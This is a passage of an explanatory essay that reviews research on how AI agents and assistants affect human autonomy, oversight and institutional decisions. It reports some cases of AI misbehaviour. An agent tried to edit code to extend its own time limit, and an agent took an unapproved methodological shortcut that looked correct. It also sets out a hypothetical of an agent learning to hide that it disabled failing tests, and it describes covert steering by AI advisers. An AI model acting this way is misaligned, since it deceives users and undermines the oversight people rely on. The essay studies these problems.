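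Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that the agent's arguments may have persuaded some analysts, while others just went along with it. Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument is using their own judgement, whereas someone who defers adopts the AI's position instead of settling the question themselves. But even the persuaded analysts had usually heard only one side, because the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option.

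A confident human colleague might have had much the same effect. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later estimates towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. No group of analysts worked with such a colleague, so it is hard to say how much of the influence was specific to the agent. But few people have a colleague who gives an opinion on every choice they make, and an agent can easily do this.

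### How far the trial's results reach

Only 50 analysts took part, but each made four choices, and an effect of 72 points is far too large to be due to chance. The small sample matters more for the final recommendation, which each analyst made only once. The real effect on that recommendation could be zero or considerably larger than 17 points.

The researchers registered their plan for analysing the data after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register such plans to show that they did not try several analyses and report the most striking one, so registering late weakens that assurance. This is another reason to be cautious about the smaller effects, but not a strong reason to doubt the 86% figure, which is a simple count.

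A more important limit is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might set out both options, or argue less firmly for the one it preferred, but it would probably still have a preference. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. If many analysts went along with it, they would make the same choices. The trial shows how easily an agent can sway analysts by arguing for its preferences, though most agents now probably argue for theirs less.

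The analysts also knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of this kind of work. Someone who had advised farms for twenty years might have had firm views on how to measure a good harvest. All the analysts did the same task with artificial data, and no real farmer would have lost a service through a careless choice.

A session of about an hour also cannot show a lasting loss of autonomy. After a year with the agent, the analysts might defer to it more, or they might learn its habits and start to challenge it. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and then give them similar choices without the agent. This would also help show whether they had lost the skill of making such choices, which is the worry about deskilling.

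The agent may also have made the analyses much better. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips determined which side the agent took but not who worked with an agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Even so, the gap is too large for an analyst to reasonably ignore.

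This complicates the advice to work without the agent. An analyst whose code contains a serious mistake may recommend ending a service that they would have wanted to keep. Here too, as Buijsman and colleagues argue, people can act on their values only if they can tell whether their actions serve those values. An analyst who works alone to keep to their own priorities may get the wrong answer, while one who uses the agent may get a sound analysis built partly on someone else's priorities.

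*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and finished less of the test as a result. The study had only 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, so it cannot show that delegating caused the invalid solutions. But it suggests that exercising one's own judgement when working with an agent takes time, and that the agent's speed may tempt people not to take that time.

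### Cognitive surrender

People may defer to an AI system because they stop checking once it has given them an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slower deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning an AI system does outside the person's head. People can use System 3 to support or replace their own thinking, and they surrender when it overrides both their intuition and their deliberation.

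Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), nearly 10,000 trials. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five cents. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

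These puzzles suit the purpose because a little deliberation is enough to expose a wrong answer. Someone who checks the AI system's answers as carefully as they should check their own intuition will often reject the wrong ones. But PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people's accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the AI system's answers. Many of them therefore can't have been checking very carefully.

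The experiments are nearly the reverse of the trial with the analysts. Each puzzle, such as working out the price of a ball, had a right answer that didn't depend on anyone's values. The experiments could therefore show people accepting errors, but not giving up a choice that depended on their values. A participant might accept a machine's answer to a puzzle and still think hard about whether to have an operation. They might also accept the answer because they have learned that such systems are usually right about arithmetic, which is reasonable even though it sometimes leads to mistakes.

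Shaw himself told PsyPost that the experiments were a clean demonstration of the phenomenon and did not map how people use AI in ordinary life, and that AI can improve judgement in many settings. The experiments also measured what people did while an AI system was available, and someone who surrenders on one puzzle may still be just as able to solve the next one alone. The results make it plausible that people who use AI every day get out of the habit of checking its answers, but researchers would have to test the same people again after months of use to demonstrate this.

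### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Laboratory tasks leave out the personal decisions that people care about most. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such decisions in 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers used AI models to classify and summarise the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

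They studied what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could falsely tell the person that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment. Or, when they are short of time, it could draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. In the last case, the person knows the facts and their own values, but the comment does not reflect either.

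A transcript rarely reveals a user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the AI system confirms delusional beliefs, or the user relies on it to judge right and wrong or lets it make many personal decisions. The researchers compare this potential to the risk a patient takes when visiting a doctor. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own health, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient wants.

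Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be about 76,000 conversations.

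Milder cases were more common and concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating, and the AI system gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. In another, it called users' partners toxic or manipulative and told the users to leave them.

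Some of this potential may be harmless. A person who finds writing difficult might ask AI for help with every message to their sister and be happy with the results. On Prunkl's view, they would give up no autonomy if they did this voluntarily and understood what they were doing. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deference is not always disempowering, so their figures for potential are best read as counts of conversations where something could go wrong.

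They also looked for signs that it had gone wrong, such as a user who regretted a message or acted on a false belief. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Some users sent messages that the AI system had drafted and later described a loss of authenticity quite directly, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of the users with distorted beliefs expressed no regret and kept those beliefs.

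Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a conversation to say that they regret it. This is reasonable, but the measured rates could also be too high. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% if there were no real cases. The main classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates mild from moderate. The quoted regrets are therefore stronger evidence that such harm occurs than the percentages are of its frequency.

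In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. People may rate a reply before they see its consequences, and they enjoy hearing that they are right and their partner is wrong. They may also actually want someone else to decide. Developers who train models to earn good ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

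An experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 supports this doubt about ratings. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some of their 233 participants an AI adviser with hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Participants made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a friend. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

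*Who's in Charge?* cannot show whether anyone became less autonomous over time, because Sharma and colleagues saw single conversations and could not follow a user from one to the next. They hypothesise that small distortions may compound, so that a person who acts on values that are not their own ends up in a life that does not suit them. Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because users were handing over more of their judgement, or only because different people had begun to leave ratings.

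### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence that AI systems have little influence on people's views comes from an eight-week field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks in which everyone got used to the chatbot, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

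Some of the participants who kept the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, but only about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

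The covert version failed partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. People whose earlier conversations offered more chances to raise the subject encountered the arguments more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

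This is some evidence against Buijsman and colleagues' fear that small shifts in people's values build up into large ones. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing. However, people in the covert group had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks. Someone who asks an agent for help with every email and purchase might be exposed to its preferences many times a day. A view on basic income is also much less central to most people's lives than what they want from a job or a marriage.

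A smaller experiment in the same project is more concerning. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly presented a favourable view of social media to half of them. That half came to see social media more favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. So an AI system can change people's opinions for at least a few weeks when they discuss the subject with it at length. This is not yet a lasting loss of autonomy, because people may later reconsider.

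The trial with the analysts and the covert persuasion experiment took place under very different conditions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot that is meant to bring up basic income has to wait for someone to mention money. Claude Code did not have to wait, because the analysts were already discussing their task with it and could not finish without choosing a measure of productivity. Like the analysts, people who ask an agent to find a flat or plan a treatment bring it a decision they need to make, often before they have formed a view. The low figure from the covert experiment is therefore reassuring about political manipulation by chatbots, but much less so about decisions that people ask an agent to help with.

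### Who decides in coding sessions

Programmers have worked with agents longer than most people, and records of their sessions suggest that they keep a good deal of control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

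This looks like a healthy division of labour. In the report's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python tells the agent exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must enforce, then notices a case that the program handles wrongly. The accountant controls everything they have reason to care about. They could not have written the program alone, so the agent has let them do more of what they wanted. Sessions in which the user seemed to know the subject well were also more likely to succeed, and the agent did more work for each instruction from these users.

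But the figures show who made each decision in the transcript, which may differ from whose judgement determined it. If the agent recommends measuring yield per hectare and the user tells it to go ahead, the classifier could reasonably credit the user with the decision. The trial's analysts also chose their own methods in this sense, and their choices matched the agent's side 86% of the time. Choosing an approach is a planning decision under Anthropic's definition, so the 70% of planning decisions that people appear to make could include many in which they deferred to the agent.

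The line between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it is also less clear outside programming. Ana's agent applied the salary rule that removed most of the charities, and a classifier would probably have labelled that an execution decision. Programmers can often leave such details to the agent because they can test whether the program works, but Ana has no similar way to find out whether she might have been happier at a charity.

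The averages do not show whether the same people hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent, which a study of lasting loss would have to measure. The researchers also excluded non-interactive use, in which the agent works without a person there to answer questions or redirect it. Such use makes up a substantial share of what Claude Code does.

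## Can a person effectively supervise an AI agent?

Someone who makes all the planning decisions still has to check whether the agent followed them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that this is much harder than AI companies suggest. They call the distance between what the user wanted and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. It can arise when an agent misreads the goal and plans competently for something else, or when it makes a sensible plan but takes a shortcut in carrying it out. For example, the company Sakana AI built an agent to run scientific experiments and limited how long each experiment could take. When some ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

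Passi and Singh think a supervisor needs knowledge, observation, control and intervention to deal with such failures. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to go wrong. Observation means being able to see and interpret what it is doing, including its assumptions and intermediate steps. Control means being able to direct it, for example by restricting which files it can open. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, correct or reverse its work.

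Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong. Ana, for instance, could stop any of her sixty applications, but she could not see the adverts her agent had discarded. Passi and Singh report that the builders of the agents they observed mostly offered ways to intervene, with some control, but did much less to support knowledge and observation. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. A person who has only the prompt may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

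### One fly in place of many

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code perform ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies moving while a small light turned on and off. Software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory usually calculates each fly's average speed in both conditions, then averages across the flies.

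The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the researchers' margin for a correct answer. Anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. But after the team went through the records of the run, Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly with a heavily labelled track to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at about the average speed.

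The method matters even though the answer was right. Suppose nine flies had ignored the light and a tenth had sped up sharply. An agent would have reported a strong effect if it picked the tenth fly and no effect if it picked any other, and its file would have looked equally tidy either way. One fly also cannot show how much flies differ in their response, which a biologist may well want to know.

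The researchers could have rejected the file or run the agent again at any time. But they did not see the step that went wrong until they read the records, and they had no particular reason to expect it. They were also unusually good supervisors, because they had designed the task, knew the correct answer, and had the job of examining the agent's work. A biologist using the agent without already knowing the answer would have had nothing to compare its result with.

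The team could have prevented this shortcut by telling the agent to calculate an average for each fly. They debated how much of the method to put in their instructions. The agent has to fill in whatever the instructions leave out, but writing detailed instructions means the scientist has to spell out each step and anticipate the shortcuts, which is a good part of the work they hoped to hand over.

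This case also shows that stopping errors is different from keeping a decision one's own. The output contained no error, but the agent had replaced the laboratory's method with one the scientists had not chosen and would have rejected. Scientists exercise much of their judgement in choosing methods. If these scientists had published the result without looking further, they would have been defending a number that did not come from their own standards of evidence.

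### Bainbridge's irony and the problem of volume

Ryo's team at least learned the agent's weaknesses by studying it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that most people who supervise agents will get worse at it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other researchers' findings. It starts with how much an agent does, moves on to people's fading attention and skills, and ends with how developers train the next agent.

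The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about people who monitor automated industrial processes. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the rare cases the machine cannot handle. But the routine work kept the operator skilled and aware of what was going on. So the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Passi and Singh similarly think a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user has less reason to stay alert.

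Agents make this worse by producing more than people can read. In an example that Passi and Singh cite, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. To stop a mistake before it affected the answer, a person would have had to read the messages as they appeared and keep up with changes of plan. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write.

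Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that this is only a presentation problem that better tools will solve, and some of their proposed remedies are tools. But they argue that explanations of an agent's work can be wrong and that users rarely read them closely. They add that a better interface cannot by itself fully solve approval fatigue or make up for an overseer whose abilities do not match the system.

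Ryo's work suggests that tools can help a lot with supervision, at least for experts. In another task, the agent had to identify when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo drew a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. He knew that a walking fly's legs alternate, so he could tell from the graph within seconds if the data were badly wrong, without reading any log. But he had not designed the graph to show whether the labels were all one frame late, and it would not reveal that error. This can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

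The objection therefore holds for much of the volume problem, but not all of it. Better tools also raise an autonomy problem that Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss. A tool that saves people from reading everything has to select what they see. If the agent's developer makes that selection, the developer decides which of the agent's choices the user can reconsider. A well-designed screen might show Ana the wording of every letter but leave out the rule that removed the charities.

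### Approval fatigue

Many agents stop and ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Mitchell and colleagues next point to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from being asked repeatedly. There is now some large-scale data on how people respond to these requests.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. To test how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers,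 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

Anthropic's figures may overstate how badly people supervise agents, but even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them. The testers knew they were in a study, and none of their own files were at risk, so people at work would probably refuse more often. The decline over the session may also have occurred partly because people who click quickly get through more requests. And Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to stress how badly people do.

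Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some probably did not read the request or did not understand it. Others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This can affect an overseer who is fresh and paying attention, and Mitchell and colleagues treat it separately from fatigue. They add that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, as happens with an approval request.

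Programmers who carefully review the code their agents write do not seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. About half of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that they carefully reviewed most or all of this code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code is not enough to catch harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or open a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code.

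Knowing about the risks did not help either. Of the programmers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The programmers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may be off, but the results give no sign that warning people about agents makes them read the requests.

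Users treat plans very differently from requests to run a command. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. One likely reason is that users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a request to run a command in the middle of a task requires them to judge technical risk, on which many will have no opinion.

This is fairly good news for autonomy, because a plan usually contains more of the choices that depend on a person's values. But even people who reject many plans may accept others that don't reflect their own judgement. The analysts in the randomised trial took an active part in planning and still mostly chose the methods their agent argued for.

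### Do experienced users supervise less, or better?

Another objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of this from Claude Code records. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean they supervised it less. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

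Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach is sensible if the user notices problems in time, and it avoids dozens of approval requests that hardly anyone reads.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers the more sceptical reading that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone. There was little to interrupt in many of those turns, since half of all turns last 45 seconds or less.

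The rise in interruptions may also have little to do with better supervision. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required approval for every action by default at the time, so anyone who preferred to work differently had to change the settings, which people naturally do as they get to know a product. Users who reached 750 sessions were presumably those who liked working with the agent. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching a dangerous mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

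To tell whether experienced users supervise better, researchers would need to know how many serious problems arose and what share of them experienced and new users each caught. Interruption rates do not measure this. An experienced user who interrupts twice as often as a new user might be catching twice as many problems, or might be facing three times as many and missing a larger share.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that programmers who give agents more freedom make up for it in other ways. These programmers more often approved actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Programmers intervened mostly to keep the agent on course. About 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34%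 said it was because the agent was about to run a risky command.

Together with the figures on plans, this suggests that experienced programmers monitor an agent's overall direction but pay much less attention to whether its individual actions are safe. If so, human supervision may be weakest at preventing the errors that approval requests are meant to prevent. It may be better at keeping the agent to the user's own aims, at least when the user already has some.

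Mitchell and colleagues respond to the point about adaptation by arguing that agents differ from search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the user has to authorise. That shows that supervising agents takes more effort, but not that people cannot learn to do it. Their better reply is that agents are changing so quickly that people may not have time to adapt. For example, a programmer who has learned over a year that an agent often invents file names may keep checking for this after a new version has stopped doing it and started making a different mistake.

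Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can test the code. Anthropic accepts that people may adapt more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. The objection therefore holds to some extent for programmers, but less for someone like Ana, who gets little feedback to learn from.

### Do overseers lose their skills?

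Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long-term use of AI systems weakens the skills that supervision requires, such as critical thinking and knowledge of the work itself. People would lose these skills because they had handed the work over, whether or not they were supervising it. But an overseer has usually handed the work over too, so the argument still applies to supervision if deskilling is real.

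The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the about three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after.

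The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI system was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the system was off, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations. The difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. On days when the system was on, the rate was 25.3%.

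But different patients came in the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. If these people had fewer adenomas, the doctors would have found fewer without losing any skill. That would also help explain why the rate with AI was no higher than the earlier rate without it. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

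It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience had lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support may become less motivated and less focused without it. This explanation seems more likely, and it is closer to a lapse of attention than to deskilling.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested for it differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had an AI system, while they used it, and after it was removed. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before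 they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also described a longer, three-year study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the AI system.

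The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the system, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI system is gone. This is only partly comforting for someone who supervises an agent every day, since the deskilling could last as long as they have the agent. But whether it is temporary matters for their autonomy, because a person who recovers soon after giving up the agent can still take the work back.

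None of these studies tested the skills that matter most to autonomy. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from deciding whether a longer life is worth a harsh treatment. The deskilling step is therefore plausible but poorly supported, and it is probably the weakest part of Mitchell and colleagues' case. But Bainbridge's irony does not depend on deskilling alone, because an operator who still has every skill can fail to step in after losing track of what the machine is doing.

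### Training on careless approvals

Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they may count a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. Suppose an agent has finished a program and could report only that all the tests pass, or add that it switched off two failing tests. An alert overseer would want to know about the disabled tests, but a tired one might approve the first summary at once and stop to question the second. If a developer trained the agent on these approvals, it would learn to leave out such details. Overseers would then approve its work more readily but find it harder to supervise, and their next round of approvals would be even less reliable.

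Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but their evidence for it is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more favourable ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them, which is consistent with such a loop. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and they take this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct agents. But this trend also weakens their argument, because careless human approvals can do less damage if fewer of them go into training.

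A more ambitious objection is that agents will need less oversight if they are better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown alignment will remove the need for oversight. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because agents have to serve people whose needs conflict.

The objection is still partly right, since it makes sense to watch an agent that makes one serious mistake a year less closely than one that makes one a day. But it is hard to find out which kind of agent one has. A user who approves almost everything will think an agent is reliable whether or not it is. Users cannot count on specialists to find out for them either, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to monitor.

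Even a perfectly aligned agent could only follow preferences that its user had already formed. The couple discovered how much they cared about light only by viewing flats, so they could not have told an agent beforehand. Better alignment would reduce the need to watch for errors, but the couple would still have to look at some flats.

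## What happens to institutions' decisions when officials rely on automated judgement?

An official with a thousand benefit claims to process and time to read only fifty needs a way to choose which fifty, and many public offices now use an automated system for this. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes similar cases in business, where a recruiter reviews a shortlist, a credit officer studies a risk score and a procurement director reads a ranked list of suppliers. Each of them approves the final decision, but the system has already determined what they will pay attention to.

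### Ranking, filtering and defaults

A ranking matters most when officials don't have time to examine every case. If a fraud team can investigate only the fifty claims at the top of a list, the ranking determines who is investigated, even though the investigators decide every case. A filter limits the information an official can consider. Someone who reads a one-page summary of a forty-page file may think hard about it and still make the wrong decision because the summary left out a letter from an employer. And if a family's benefit stops by default unless a caseworker objects in writing, a busy caseworker will let some benefits stop that they would never have chosen to stop.

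An official who relies on an automated system keeps the formal authority to decide, but practical influence shifts to the system and its designers. A programmer who makes a missed appointment count for three points and a change of address for five is making policy, perhaps without meaning to. The official may never learn these weights. If the system instead derives its weights from past cases, the programmer may not know them either.

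Officials have always relied on other people's judgement to some extent. Ministers read summaries written by junior staff, and Mateescu notes that theories of delegation describe a trade-off between expertise and control. But a minister can ask the author of a summary what they left out. Twenty authors will also leave out different things, whereas a single formula leaves out the same thing in every case in the country. The formula has the advantages that it treats like cases alike and that an office can correct it once for everyone. But a bad judgement that one clerk would have applied to a few hundred people can reach hundreds of thousands.

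### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age reports that the department divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26. If the result differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt against them.

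Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads their wages over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they claimed.

In July 2016 the department began to replace manual checks with an online system. Recipients now had to enter old pay details or get records from former employers, and if they didn't, the department could rely on the average. BTW Media points out that this shifted the work of proof onto recipients, although they kept a formal right to a review. According to Information Age, 526,000 people received debt notices.

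The department kept raising debts this way until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism since 2016. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act 1991. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", as LSJ reports.

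The recipients lost personal autonomy. Some took out loans or emptied their retirement savings to pay money they didn't owe, and the demands arrived before anyone had considered their circumstances. Australians also lost some collective autonomy, because their parliament had set the rule for calculating a claimant's income and a department in effect replaced it with one that no legislator had voted for.

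More human checking might not have prevented Robodebt's errors. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* identifies the lack of human oversight as what set the scheme apart from earlier uses of algorithms. But Robodebt began with a manual stage in 2015, and officials had used income averaging before that. An official who checked each case by dividing annual income by 26 would have made the same mistake more slowly. To avoid it, officials would have needed time to look for payslips and the authority to drop a debt when there were none.

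### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Clerks in Polish job centres had the authority to overrule the computer system that profiled unemployed people. According to GISWatch, job centres sorted people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign a profile. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, the questions sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22. Someone who could not work because their mother was ill and the village bus had stopped running would have had to choose one obstacle.

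The profile determined what help a person could apply for. HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave access to very little of what the job centres offered.

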